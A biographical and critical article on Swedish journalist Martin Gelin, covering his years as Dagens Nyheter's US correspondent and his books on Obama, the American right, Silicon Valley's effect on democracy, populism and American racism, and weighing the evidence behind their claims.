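# Martin Gelin, Swedish journalist and US correspondent for Dagens Nyheter

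## Early journalism, the New York posting and the first books, to 2016

Martin Gelin is a Swedish journalist who has spent most of his career explaining the United States to Swedish readers. He became US correspondent for Dagens Nyheter in 2011 and returned to Europe after about twenty years in the United States. His books cover Barack Obama, the American conservative movement, Hillary Clinton, Silicon Valley and American racism, and he has more recently written about technology billionaires and AI.

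Dagens Nyheter (DN) is a national daily based in Stockholm and part of the Bonnier News group. The World Economic Forum's profile of its editor-in-chief, Peter Wolodarski, calls it Sweden's leading daily.

### The New York posting

None of the published biographies covers Gelin's education or first jobs in the Swedish press. His documented career starts in 2001, the year from which BookBeat, a Swedish e-book and audiobook service, counts his work as a journalist in the United States on its page for *Den amerikanska högern*. The next documented date is 2006, when Obama was a first-term senator and Gelin wrote the earliest articles in a collection he published in 2013 and named after Obama. Gelin had therefore spent a decade in the country, and probably five years writing about its politics, before DN gave him the job.

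Biographies of Gelin differ by a year on when he became DN's US correspondent. The Portobello Bookshop's *Martin Gelin* page, the fullest of them, gives 2011, while the *Martin Gelin* page of Nieman Reports, from the journalism foundation at Harvard, gives 2010. The Portobello page is probably the more recent of the two, since it credits him with eight books and the Nieman page credits him with six.

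Gelin and Pettersson (2018) each wrote a personal foreword to *Internet är trasigt* (The Internet Is Broken), their critical book about Silicon Valley. In his, Gelin says that he would probably not have become DN's correspondent without new digital platforms. He writes that they let him report on American politics in more detail, with more enthusiasm and at a faster pace than the established media had managed, and that he eagerly took up each new platform as a chance to make journalism that was funnier, smarter, faster and deeper.

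The claim is plausible. American politics produces an enormous amount of material, and a Swedish newspaper of the 2000s could print only a small part of it, a day late. Somebody living in New York and publishing online could follow a primary campaign almost hour by hour. But this is Gelin's own account of his luck, and it serves the book in which it appears, since a disappointed enthusiast makes a more persuasive critic of Facebook and Google than somebody who disliked them from the start. He does not name the platforms or describe how DN's editors came to hire him. A more traditional explanation is that by 2011 he had already published a book on the most closely watched American election in decades. Both explanations could easily be true, and the online reporting may well have led to the book contract.

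The Embassy of Sweden's undated press list, *Swedish Correspondents & Journalists in the United States*, names Gelin as DN's New York correspondent and Karin Eriksson as its Washington correspondent. Swedish public radio, the broadcasters SVT and TV4 and the rival daily Svenska Dagbladet also had their correspondents in Washington. Gelin was not on the embassy's separate list of New York freelancers. DN's division of labour, at least when the list was compiled, probably suited a reporter whose best-known book came out of travelling around the country and meeting activists.

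### From Obama's promise to Clinton's campaign

Gelin's first political book, *Det amerikanska löftet* (The American Promise), was published by Atlas in 2009 and followed Obama's path to the White House. It was for readers who had not followed American politics closely. One Swedish reader, on the *Martin Gelin* page of the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, admits to having cared little about the subject until just before the 2008 election. This reader came to the book six years later and liked it because it explained the American system simply without talking down. One reader's opinion is weak evidence, but it does show that the book could make American politics clear to someone in Sweden, as a correspondent's book for a home audience has to.

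For his second book, Gelin moved to the publisher Natur & Kultur and turned to the political right. *Den amerikanska högern* (The American Right, which some English biographies call The American Conservatives) appeared in 2012, the year Obama won a second term. It is the most important of the four early books and is discussed separately below.

*Barack Obamas kompromisser* (Barack Obama's Compromises) followed in 2013 and collected articles from 2006 to that year. The change from "promise" in the title of the Obama book four years earlier to "compromises" suggests that the mood had shifted, though titles are weak evidence and the collection begins well before Obama became president.

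*Den längsta kampen* (The Longest Struggle) came out in 2016 with the subtitle "Hillary Clinton's road to power", which echoes the first Obama book's subtitle about the road to the White House. The subtitle surely anticipated a Clinton presidency, though it could also describe her rise to senator and secretary of state. Clinton lost to Donald Trump that November. The result helped the 2012 book more, because readers who had expected to need a guide to Clinton now wanted one to the Republicans.

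### Den amerikanska högern

The book is reportage. According to the publisher's text on BookBeat, Gelin met lobbyists in Washington, Christian families in the South, libertarians in Las Vegas and citizen militias on the Mexican border. A second reader on LibraryThing adds conservative activists at home in southern California, Mormons in Utah and, in the poorest state in the country, supporters of the Tea Party, the revolt against taxes, Obama and the Republican leadership that began in 2009.

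The publisher quotes only favourable reviews of the book. The historian Lars Trägårdh, writing in Sydsvenskan, was pleased that Gelin refused to write in black and white. He saw in the book a wish to understand the enthusiasm of young Republicans rather than confirm tired European prejudices. Janerik Larsson, in the centre-right magazine Neo, called it a very impressive deep dive into a many-sided movement, by an investigative journalist who did not shy away from close contact with reality. Per Wirtén, at the left-leaning Dagens Arena, thought it essential for anyone who wants to understand the United States. Ulrika Kärnborg in Aftonbladet counted it among the most important books of the year.

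Reviewers on both sides of Swedish politics found the portraits fair, which is hard to achieve with this subject. None of the quoted lines addresses the book's historical thesis, and Larsson's "many-sided" is slightly at odds with it.

According to the publisher's summary, the book connects the conservative radicals of the 1960s to today's right-wing populism, meaning politics that sets a native "people" against elites and outsiders. In 2012 Trump was not yet president, and the latest populists in the book would have been the Tea Party. The original subtitle was "The Republicans' revolution and the future of the USA". The reissue has "from Nixon to Trump" instead, and Gelin's new foreword, written in 2018, ties the older history to the 2016 election. The version of the thesis that ends with Trump is therefore a later interpretation, not a prediction. Still, to the book's credit, Gelin had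 spent time with border militias and Tea Party supporters in the years before 2012 and found people whose grievances Trump would later campaign on.

*The Right* (Carlson, 2022) is useful for checking Gelin's thesis. It reviews a history by the conservative American writer Matthew Continetti and appeared in the Swedish political science journal Statsvetenskaplig tidskrift. Benny Carlson, an economic historian at Lund, names Gelin's book first among Swedish works on the subject and notes that it came before Trump's revolt. He does not test its thesis, but the history he summarises contains most of what a reader needs to test it.

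Much of it supports Gelin. In the years before Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, Robert Welch founded the John Birch Society, spread conspiracy theories and accused President Eisenhower of being a communist. The New Right of the 1970s attacked abortion law, school busing, taxes and the media. It was followed by Jerry Falwell's Moral Majority, Rush Limbaugh's talk radio and the Tea Party. Half a century after Welch, conspiracy theorists claimed that Obama was a Kenyan, a Muslim and a communist. Continetti, who is sympathetic to conservatism, writes that by Obama's second term the populist right cared less about preserving institutions than about "tearing them down". He also places Trump in a line of American villains that includes George Wallace, the segregationist governor of the 1960s.

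Other parts of the same history fit badly. Trump's slogan "America First" goes back to the aviator Charles Lindbergh and the isolationists around the Second World War, whose position Patrick Buchanan revived after the Soviet Union fell. That tradition is older than the 1960s and mostly bypasses that decade, because opposition to communism, including communism abroad, united the factions of the Cold War right. Ronald Reagan is also hard to place. He made his name as a speaker in the 1964 campaign, so he belongs to the thread if anyone does, but his programme was nearly the opposite of Trump's. Carlson describes Reagan as standing for optimism, free trade and free movement, and Trump for pessimism, protectionism and barriers.

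Nixon, the new subtitle's starting point, is an even odder choice if the story is meant to begin with radicals. Conservatives rallied to him because they thought he was electable. In office he was fairly gentle with the welfare state, and his approach to China worried the right.

Continetti describes a hundred-year contest between populists and elites within the right. Carlson concludes that the movement belongs permanently to neither insiders nor outsiders, and that the outsiders happened to be dominant when he wrote. This seems closer to the evidence than one continuous line. A style of politics has persisted since the 1960s, marked by conspiracy theories, hostility to the party establishment and racial resentment. There is much less continuity on trade, immigration and foreign policy, and most of the 1980s fits poorly with a literal reading of "from Nixon to Trump".

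Gelin seems to have thought a purely American explanation was too narrow. In his foreword to *Internet är trasigt*, from the same year as the new foreword to the older book, he writes that national, cultural and economic explanations felt insufficient to connect what had happened in countries as different as the Philippines, Hungary, India and the United States. This is compatible with his earlier account, since a long domestic history can explain which ideas were already present in the Republican Party, while something international can explain why similar movements succeeded elsewhere at about the same time. But by 2018 he saw the history going back to the 1960s as only part of what had happened.

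### Essays in English and broadcasting

Besides his work for DN, Gelin has written in English for more than a dozen outlets, according to the Portobello Bookshop, including The New York Times, The Guardian, Foreign Policy, Slate, Granta and the Los Angeles Review of Books. Some of the essays follow directly from his books. *In the Shadow of Reagan*, published in Boston Review, argues that the "corporate autocracy" Reagan unleashed is only a few decades old, and that people created it and can undo it.

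In *The Misogyny of Climate Deniers* (2019), an essay for The New Republic, Gelin asks why right-wing men were so hostile to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He opens with Bjørn Lomborg, a writer sceptical of climate alarm. Lomborg had built his brand on staying calm, yet he sent half a dozen tweets in one summer mocking or criticising Thunberg, who was 16. Gelin then discusses researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden who had for years studied a link between climate denial and the anti-feminist far right. Two of them, Jonas Anshelm and Martin Hultman, published an analysis in 2014 of the language of a focus group of climate sceptics.

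That evidence is suggestive but narrow, because the language of one group can show that two attitudes occur together in that group, but not how common the combination is or whether one attitude produces the other. Gelin's wording is more careful than the headline. He writes that white men leading the attacks on Thunberg is "consistent with" the research. In a hostile reply, The Spectator Australia complained that the essay treated criticism as harassment, called Ocasio-Cortez's Green New Deal uncosted and ridiculous, and advised the movement to find more credible leaders. The plan's cost has no bearing on what the Swedish researchers found.

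A second Boston Review essay, "The Prophet of the Far Right", is about why so many left-wing readers like the French novelist Michel Houellebecq, whose hostility to Islam and chauvinism have made him a favourite of right-wing extremists. Books Inq's *Hmm …* (2020), a post on a literary blog, reprints a passage about the open letter that Houellebecq wrote during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Parts of the French left hoped that the pandemic would make people rethink who holds power, but Houellebecq expected it only to speed up trends he had complained about for years, such as video on demand and contactless payment. He predicted that the world afterwards would be the same, "just a bit worse". Left-wing readers may like him partly because they can share his gloom about technology without sharing his other views.

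Gelin comments regularly on foreign affairs for Swedish television and radio, and the BBC, CNN and NPR have interviewed him. None of the biographies lists a podcast. He has lectured at Columbia University, New York University and the University of Hong Kong.

### Prizes and the number of books

*Den amerikanska högern* was a finalist for the August Prize, Sweden's national book award, in 2012, as was *Internet är trasigt* in a later year. Neither won. The Portobello Bookshop also credits Gelin with the Stockholm Prize and the Johan Hansson Prize, without specifying the books or years. It also lists grants from seven bodies, including the Stieg Larsson Foundation, the Japan Foundation and the Swedish Authors Union, and says his work has been translated into seven languages.

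The number of books depends on who is counting. Nieman Reports and Quartz's *Martin Gelin* page both have six, Portobello has eight, and LibraryThing has eleven works. The publishers' details that Gelin and Pettersson and Carlson give yield this list of political books up to 2019:

| Year | Title | Publisher | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Det amerikanska löftet* | Atlas | |
| 2012 | *Den amerikanska högern* | Natur & Kultur | |
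| 2013 | *Barack Obamas kompromisser* | Natur & Kultur | |
| 2016 | *Den längsta kampen* | Natur & Kultur | |
| 2018 | *Internet är trasigt* | Natur & Kultur | Karin Pettersson |
| 2019 | *Hotet mot demokratin* | Historiska Media | Erik Åsard |

The last of these, *Hotet mot demokratin* (The Threat to Democracy), is a study of right-wing populism in Europe and the United States. BookBeat's page for the book lists Åsard as a professor emeritus.

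Gelin's books also include two guides to New York. *New York*, written with the journalist Eva Wisten, is a large guide that covers subjects from subway mosaics to the best bánh mì in Chinatown, according to BookBeat. *New York för foodisar* is a restaurant guide that, also according to BookBeat, draws on 17 years of research. If that research began when Gelin started working in the US, the guide would date from around 2018.

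Gelin therefore published six political books up to 2019, or eight books including the guides. *White Storm*, on racism and American democracy, and a farewell book to New York bring the total to ten. Portobello's count of eight could also refer to the six political books plus those last two, since it describes them as being about "American politics and culture". The eleventh work on LibraryThing may be a translation or separate edition.

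## Reporting from Silicon Valley and The Internet Is Broken, 2015 to 2018

Gelin's earlier political books had been about presidents, candidates and parties, so technology companies were an unusual subject for him. For several years he travelled regularly to Silicon Valley, where Google, Facebook and Apple have their headquarters, mostly to write features for DN but also to do slower, more tentative research for a book. He rented small flats in Palo Alto and Cupertino and went to informal meet-ups, conferences and extravagant product launches. In his foreword to *Internet är trasigt*, which he and Pettersson published in 2018, he explains that he wanted to understand the values of these companies. He had studied the American right in much the same way.

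In a scene in the first chapter, from the spring of 2015, Gelin is in a conference room at Facebook with Greg Marra, the 26-year-old product manager for the news feed. The feed is the stream of news, comments, videos and updates that Facebook's software picks for each user. Journalists had just begun to describe Marra as the most powerful person in news. Marra tries to avoid a question about his social responsibility and says his job is just to give users what they want.

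The answer has some merit, since a newspaper that ignores its readers' wishes also goes out of business. But someone at Facebook had to decide what counts as a user wanting something, and a click, a long read and an angry comment are quite different measures of that. On these trips, Gelin noticed a contrast between the companies' influence on the world and the lack of open discussion about it. The scene appeared in print three years later, after Trump's election and the massacres in Burma, so some of its irony probably comes from hindsight.

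The most alarming warnings often came from employees. Over coffee, people at Google, Facebook and Twitter told Gelin that they had lost their idealism, had tried hopelessly to influence a giant bureaucracy, and kept worrying that they were worsening the problems they cared about most. He gives no numbers in the foreword, and contented employees have less reason to confide in a critical reporter. The conversations are good evidence that some employees had these doubts, but they don't reliably show how many did.

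### From enthusiast to critic

Gelin once shared the dream that the internet would strengthen democracy, improve journalism and broaden political conversation, a dream he calls perhaps slightly naive. He also believed he owed his DN job partly to new platforms, which are online services such as Facebook or YouTube that select and spread users' posts.

Gelin's change of mind can't be dated exactly, but his doubts probably began before Trump's victory in 2016, since friends asked him early in the project why he was so critical of Facebook and Google, which seemed nice enough to them. His wider thesis about democracy took shape around the time of the election. Shortly afterward, he listened to historians, editors and political scientists at a university in New York discuss the global success of anti-liberal movements. They talked about economic injustice, migration and climate change, but nobody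 mentioned the internet.

By the summer of 2018, Gelin saw no excuse for trusting the industry's leaders to repair the damage. Google was developing a censored search engine with the Chinese government, Facebook defended Holocaust deniers' right to use its platform, and Twitter stood by the conspiracy site Infowars. He distrusted the people in charge but still thought the internet could be good for democracy.

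His co-author, Karin Pettersson, ran the editorial page of the Swedish daily Aftonbladet for more than seven years. During that time, strangers told her every day that she was worthless, a traitor, or ought to be raped. She writes that she slept better once she left. Pettersson had founded the news magazine Fokus and worked for the Social Democratic Party, according to the author profile accompanying Pettersson (2019), *The trilemma of Big Tech*, and she became Aftonbladet's culture editor.

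She spent a year at Harvard and MIT before the book came out. In one Harvard class, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked whether it was a problem if Google's top result for Judaism was antisemitic propaganda. Only about a third of the students thought so, which shocked her. Zittrain found the figure interesting because hardly any students would have thought so a couple of years earlier.

The forewords do not credit individual chapters to Gelin or Pettersson. Gelin clearly supplied the Silicon Valley reporting, and Pettersson the experience of online abuse and a year of academic discussion. The forewords present the interviews elsewhere as joint work. These were with far-right extremists in Hungary, dissidents in Hong Kong, and defenders of press freedom in Istanbul and Mexico City. Google's Swedish office would not arrange an interview.

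### The argument

The argument starts in the 1990s, when the web spread after the fall of the Berlin Wall and optimists expected even China to become a democracy soon. Instead, democracy has declined in more than half the world's countries since 2006, according to the monitoring group Freedom House, which Gelin cites. Authoritarian leaders gained power, and courts and newspapers weakened, in countries as different as Hungary and Burma. People in each country tend to blame their own institutions. But these local explanations often seem to contradict each other, so Gelin looks for something these countries have in common, and finds it in how people now get their news.

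Pettersson argues that social media create feedback loops in which angry people increasingly get heard, and that propagandists are good at exploiting this. The effects reach people who never use the platforms, because politicians and journalists respond to what happens there. The historian Anne Applebaum told Gelin and Pettersson that people's anger was out of proportion to what was happening in the economy, and attributed part of the gap to how the internet works.

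Gelin writes that the internet and social media are neither the only nor the main explanation for the crisis of democracy, and Pettersson writes that they interact with changes in the economy, norms and social structures.

They were wise to do so, because the coincidence is weak evidence. Social media reached almost every country at about the same time, including those whose democracies stayed healthy, so their arrival cannot by itself explain why democracy declined in Hungary but not in Denmark. Facebook also opened to the general public only in September 2006, too late to explain the first years of the decline. Burma was hardly a democracy in retreat, since it had started to liberalise in 2011 after decades of military rule.

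None of this rules out the more modest idea that platforms make existing conflicts worse. Testing it requires comparing places or periods that differ in their exposure to social media but are otherwise alike.

### Burma

*The Internet Is Broken* opens with its gravest case, the use of Facebook against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of Burma (officially Myanmar). By the spring of 2018 more than 700,000 of them had fled to Bangladesh to escape massacres by the army and its supporters. Extremist Buddhist groups and military police had spread lies and fabricated pictures about them on Facebook. Some groups also used the site to find politically active Rohingya to attack. When Rohingya tried to publicise the violence, officials campaigned to get them suspended from the site.

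Facebook had no office in the country. It banned some anti-Muslim slurs and worked with local media on advice about spotting false information. In the month that the first reports of genocide reached Western media, Adam Mosseri, a senior Facebook executive, told a conference that he didn't think humanity would come to regret spreading the internet.

Gelin and Pettersson partly blame a deal between Facebook and the state telecoms company MPT. The year before the genocide, the two companies began giving millions of people free access to a very limited internet on which Facebook was one of the few usable services. After that, they write, the number of internet users rose from 2 million to 30 million.

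The deal was real, and the website Internet in Myanmar listed MPT's free light version of Facebook in late 2016. The numbers are wrong, or at least the causal explanation is. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2016* reports that internet use rose from under 2 percent of the population in 2013 to 22 percent, or about 12 million people, in 2015, before the MPT offer. Mobile phone service once cost thousands of dollars, but the price collapsed after 2011, and two foreign operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, entered the market in 2014. Telenor also let its customers use Facebook without data charges, according to Melbourne Asia Review.

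The endpoint of 30 million also looks too high. Freedom House put internet users at just over a third of the population in 2018, or roughly 18 million, and Melbourne Asia Review counts 21 million Facebook users in January 2019. The higher figure may be closer to the number of SIM cards, since many people had more than one. Facebook was still practically the whole internet for most Burmese users, but the MPT contract explains much less of that than the authors suggest.

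They also make the UN investigators' conclusion stronger than it was. In the book, Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN fact-finding mission, says that social media played a decisive role in the genocide. According to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018), he told reporters that social media played a "determining role" in Myanmar and contributed substantively to "acrimony and dissension and conflict" among the public, which is a claim about hostility and not about the killings themselves.

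The mission's full report, from late August 2018, probably came too late for the book. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate, according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018). It also called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". But in a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, the report said the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real-world violence still needed to be examined.

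In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen (2024) compared parts of Myanmar with and without mobile coverage, a reasonable proxy for access to Facebook. She found no general association between access and the likelihood or intensity of ethnic conflict. The exception was the Rohingya crisis, where suggestive evidence linked access to a slightly higher probability of conflict. This method could easily miss part of the effect, because an officer can read propaganda in a town with good coverage and then burn down a village that has none.

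The crime itself is harder to dispute. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time it has condemned a state for genocide, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocide, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). This supports the authors' emphasis on hate speech, although much of it, going back decades, predates Facebook.

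### India, the Philippines and a meeting in Stockholm

India refused the kind of offer that Burma accepted. Through its Free Basics programme, Facebook wanted to give millions of people free access to a limited set of online services, while anyone who wanted the whole internet would have to pay. The telecoms regulator banned the programme for violating net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all traffic alike, and argued that it would hinder innovation and make it harder for new companies to compete. *Google, Facebook, and the Crisis of News and Democracy*, an English excerpt from the book, says that Facebook's supposed generosity came across as a clumsy and greedy attempt to take over a huge market.

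India's refusal of Free Basics shows that a government could say no to Facebook, but it does little to support the book's argument about violence. The refusal evidently didn't prevent violence, since Gelin lists India, with Burma and Sri Lanka, among the countries where the arrival of social media led to violent chaos.

In the Philippines the authors interviewed Maria Ressa, who founded the news site Rappler in 2012 and built its audience with the help of social media. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after a successful social media campaign, and Rappler reported on his "war on drugs", which the authors say had killed 20,000 people. Organised trolls then called Ressa and her staff CIA agents and communists and threatened her with rape and murder. She told the authors that she was fighting both the government's propaganda and Facebook, which had taken no responsibility for the lies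 on its platform.

Ressa is a persuasive witness partly because she, like Gelin, had been an enthusiast. Her account is strong evidence that a government's supporters can use Facebook to intimidate journalists. It doesn't establish whether Duterte would have lost without Facebook, which is much harder to determine.

In the autumn of 2017 Richard Gingras, Google's vice president for news, came to Stockholm to promote a subscription service to media executives. Peter Wolodarski, DN's editor-in-chief, told him that Nazis were using YouTube to harass journalists and asked when Google would remove such material. Gingras grew annoyed and replied that "the law is the law" and that Google could not judge what was real journalism.

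Gelin and Pettersson see this as a refusal to face the problem. Swedish law protects speech unusually well, and Swedish newspapers follow a voluntary code of ethics that is stricter than the law. Propaganda sites imitate newspapers and ignore the code but mostly stay within the law, and on Google and Facebook they look like any other news source.

That is a good argument for labelling or ranking sites differently, but a weaker one for removing them, since a Californian company that deleted legal Swedish speech would be using the kind of power that Gelin and Pettersson think it shouldn't have. They also had a stake in the dispute, because Gelin wrote for Wolodarski's newspaper, Pettersson had long worked for Aftonbladet, and both papers competed with Google for advertising.

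### The 50 percent claim

Gelin's foreword includes one number that would be evidence for the thesis. He cites a New York Times article from that summer about two British researchers who found that attacks on refugees in Germany had risen by 50 percent in places where Facebook use was well above the national average. This is a fair paraphrase of the article. The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* quotes it as giving a figure of "about 50 percent" wherever use per person was one standard deviation above average. But the researchers, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, were Germans at the University of Warwick, as DW's *A new study suggest that Facebook fuels hate crimes* (2018) points out.

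Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, had no direct data on how much people used Facebook. Instead, they identified people who had interacted with the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Germany's largest far-right party, and found a home town for almost 40,000 of them. They used this to calculate the number of AfD page users per inhabitant in each of 4,466 municipalities. They then counted how many posts on the page mentioned refugees in each of 111 weeks from January 2015, and checked whether attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities with many AfD page users during weeks with many such posts.

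The attacks did rise more there. The page had about 123 more posts about refugees in a tense week than in a calm one, and Hannover and Bochum differ by about 2.9 AfD page users per 10,000 inhabitants. Multiplying these differences by the estimated coefficient of 0.369 and dividing by 10,000 gives about 0.013 extra attacks a week per 10,000 asylum seekers, or about 35 percent of the average of 0.038. This increase applies to tense weeks compared with calm ones and to users of one far-right page, so it does not show that towns with more Facebook use have 50 percent more attacks.

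The researchers tried to measure ordinary Facebook use through the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread that Germans of every class and region eat. They found the same pattern with data on 21,915 users of the page.

Müller and Schwarz's best evidence that posts led to attacks comes from outages. They found that the link between the two disappeared during eight large Facebook outages and 313 severe local internet outages. If attacks merely prompted people to post, a week without Facebook would reduce the posts and leave the attacks unchanged. When they simulated random outages 500 times, only about 3 percent of the simulations gave a stronger statistical result.

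This is clever, but the local outages involve very few events. The data contain 3,335 incidents over nearly 500,000 municipality-weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally include about two incidents. The Facebook outages affected the whole country and so cover more attacks, but there were only eight such outages.

Critics challenged the study the day after the New York Times article. The technology journalist Casey Newton collected their objections in *Facebook should help us understand the link between political speech and violence*. They said the paper lacked peer review, the Nutella sample was small, weekly data could not show whether posts or attacks came first, and an updated version had already lowered the 50 percent figure to 35 percent. Newton thought the timing problem was the most serious, but that none of the objections overturned the findings. He wished Facebook, which had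 the data to settle the matter, would find a way to help.

Müller and Schwarz (2021) later published the study in the Journal of the European Economic Association, which resolves the complaint about peer review. They have never claimed that social media create hatred "out of thin air", only that social media help to spread it. Gelin and Pettersson take a similar position, which the study supports reasonably well, though its figure is smaller than the one in the foreword.

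Research on polarisation has given the book less support. Müller and Schwarz noted in 2019 that scholars disagreed on whether social media increased or reduced it. In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2020, Americans who left Facebook for four weeks became somewhat less polarised on political issues, but also knew less about the news. Researchers ran the largest experiments around the 2020 US election, with Facebook's owner, Meta. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in Nature in 2023 that cutting the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months had no measurable effect on polarisation. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in Science the same year that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one did not significantly change polarisation either.

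These results are evidence against the idea that the feed steadily makes people more extreme. They are less informative about Burma, where millions of people were using the internet for the first time, or about how a decade of Facebook affects political parties and newspapers.

### The case for regulation

Gelin and Pettersson conclude that governments have to step in, because a handful of private companies will tend to put their owners before the citizens of the countries where they operate. They point out that even Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and generally opposes regulating it, had begun calling for a legal framework. Their main example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which gave platforms with more than two million users 24 hours to investigate complaints about illegal content and set fines of up to 50 million euros. Facebook had to hire many moderators.

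The penalties had applied only since January 2018, so it was too early to know whether the law worked. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) later found that it had worked slightly. Among the users who had been most toxic before, tweets about refugees became 19 percent less toxic, as scored by Google's software. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 percent for each standard deviation in a municipality's number of AfD followers per inhabitant. The drop was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and attitudes to refugees did not improve, so the law probably made attacks harder to organise without making people less hostile. The researchers, two of whom also wrote the earlier study, say they could not measure any harm to free speech.

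A law against illegal posts doesn't change the companies' size or business models. Pettersson went further in *The trilemma of Big Tech*, seven months after the book. She argues that a society can have any two of democracy, dominant platforms and business models that reward anger, but not all three, so it has to either break up the companies or restrict how they make money. She admits she isn't sure how to do it. The EU's Digital Services Act has replaced most of the German law. It has applied in full since February 2024 and allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

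### Reception

*Internet är trasigt* came out on 8 October 2018 and was nominated for the August Prize that year, the clearest sign of its success in Sweden. Nieman Reports ran the English excerpt, but Pettersson had been a fellow at the Nieman Foundation, so the endorsement was not entirely independent. A reviewer in the left-wing weekly Flamman listed it with Jamie Susskind's *Future Politics* as comparable to James Bridle's *New Dark Age*. The book was well timed, as Gelin writes that by 2018 he no longer had to convince anybody that Silicon Valley deserved critical coverage.

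## Racism, the return to Europe and the turn to AI, 2018 to 2026

After his book on Silicon Valley, Gelin wrote *Hotet mot demokratin* (2019) with Erik Åsard, a professor emeritus of North American studies. The book is about the rise of populist parties since the early 2000s. Their best-known leaders are Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Duterte in the Philippines and Trump. The publisher's text on BookBeat lists three questions: how right-wing populism affects liberal democracy in Europe and the United States, whether it is a real threat, and whether it is wise for the left to compete with the right in populism.

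The title more or less answers the second question, and in 2019 that answer was defensible. Freedom House had just downgraded Hungary from "free" to "partly free". A 2018 report by Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk for the Tony Blair Institute found that 23 percent of populist leaders caused significant democratic backsliding, against 6 percent of other elected leaders. That is about four times the rate, though most populists did no such damage, and the count includes left-wing ones. Norway's Progress Party, which many political scientists class as right-wing populist, had been in government since 2013 without much harm to Norwegian democracy.

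Duterte fits the group only partly. He attacked the elite in Manila, but the main victims of his drug war were poor Filipinos, not outsiders.

### White Storm

The storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 prompted Gelin to turn to American racism in *White Storm*, which draws on his two decades as a correspondent and on three centuries of history. According to the publisher's description on the bookselling site IberLibro, he sees the storming as an attack on the idea of the United States as a pluralist democracy, and considers racism at home a greater danger to the country than any foreign despot.

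Like *Den amerikanska högern*, the book is partly a travel account. Gelin visits Monticello, the Virginia estate where Thomas Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people, as well as slave plantations in Louisiana, large prisons in rural Arizona and memorials to lynching victims in Alabama. The publisher compares him to Alexis de Tocqueville and Tony Judt, two other Europeans who travelled around America trying to understand its politics.

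His main claim is that every step forward for Black Americans brings a fierce backlash from white Americans, always in proportion to the advance. The backlash takes two forms, violent extremism and a "flight from the commons", in which white people abandon public places and institutions once they have to share them.

There is good evidence for the flight. Montgomery, Alabama, closed all its parks in 1959 after Black residents sued to desegregate them. Prince Edward County in Virginia shut its public schools for five years rather than integrate them. The economist Leah Boustan estimated in 2010 that each Black arrival in a northern or western city between 1940 and 1970 led to 2.7 white departures. Her figure is hard to read as anything but flight, though a reaction to new neighbours isn't quite the same as a reaction to political progress.

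The violence also fits parts of the history very well. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white supremacists overthrew an elected city government that included Black politicians.

The word "always" is too strong. Lynchings peaked in the early 1890s, when Black Southerners were mostly losing political power. The civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 were the largest advance since Reconstruction, after the Civil War. White extremists murdered activists and bombed churches in those years, but they killed far fewer people than lynch mobs had in the 1890s. Some advances also lasted without a comparable backlash. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent in 2021.

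The political scientist Omar Wasow published a more direct test in 2020. He studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, possibly by enough to elect Nixon. The backlash therefore depended on what white voters saw on the news. These findings don't fit a rule that each advance produces a proportionate reaction, because peaceful protests won white voters over.

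Gelin's account is more convincing about the 2020 election. The publisher's description quotes a Black man at a Detroit polling station on Joe Biden's victory: "We used to pick cotton, now we pick presidents." Jesse Jackson used a version of this line in his 1984 presidential campaign. According to the description, white nationalists refuse to accept Black voters' power to choose presidents.

The election results in Michigan support him. Trump and his allies accused Detroit of fraud, yet Trump won more votes in the city than he had four years earlier, and Biden won slightly fewer than Clinton had. Biden made most of his gains elsewhere, many of them in majority-white suburbs. If Trump's supporters had only been looking for where he lost, they would have spent more time on those suburbs. This helps to explain why a false story about Detroit seemed believable to the people who entered the Capitol.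 It doesn't prove that racism motivated all of them, and many sincerely believed that the election had been stolen.

The 2024 election is harder to fit into the thesis. According to the Pew Research Center, Trump's share of the Black vote rose from 8 to 15 percent, and his share of the Hispanic vote from 36 to 48 percent. Racism could still be the largest threat to American democracy even if a growing minority of Black and Hispanic voters supports Trump for other reasons, such as prices. But a theory based mainly on white resentment does little to explain those voters, and they mattered in a close election.

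*White Storm* is also in some tension with Gelin's earlier work. In 2018 he thought national explanations were insufficient because democracy was in trouble in so many countries at once, but *White Storm* offers a national explanation. White reaction to Black progress can't account for Orbán or Duterte, so if it is the main cause in the United States, the resemblance between Trump and the other leaders in *Hotet mot demokratin* is partly a coincidence. The two views are compatible if racism determines whom American populists attack and something more general, such as the internet, determines how well they do, but that would be a weaker claim than the one in the publisher's description.

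### Leaving New York

Gelin left the United States in about 2024. His book *Imorgon är jag långt härifrån* (Tomorrow I'll Be Far From Here) is subtitled "a farewell letter to the USA". According to a review by the bookseller Adlibris (2024), he decided to move back to Europe after 23 years in the country, a little over 20 of them as a New Yorker. The departure date is an estimate, counting 23 years from 2001, when he began working there as a journalist.

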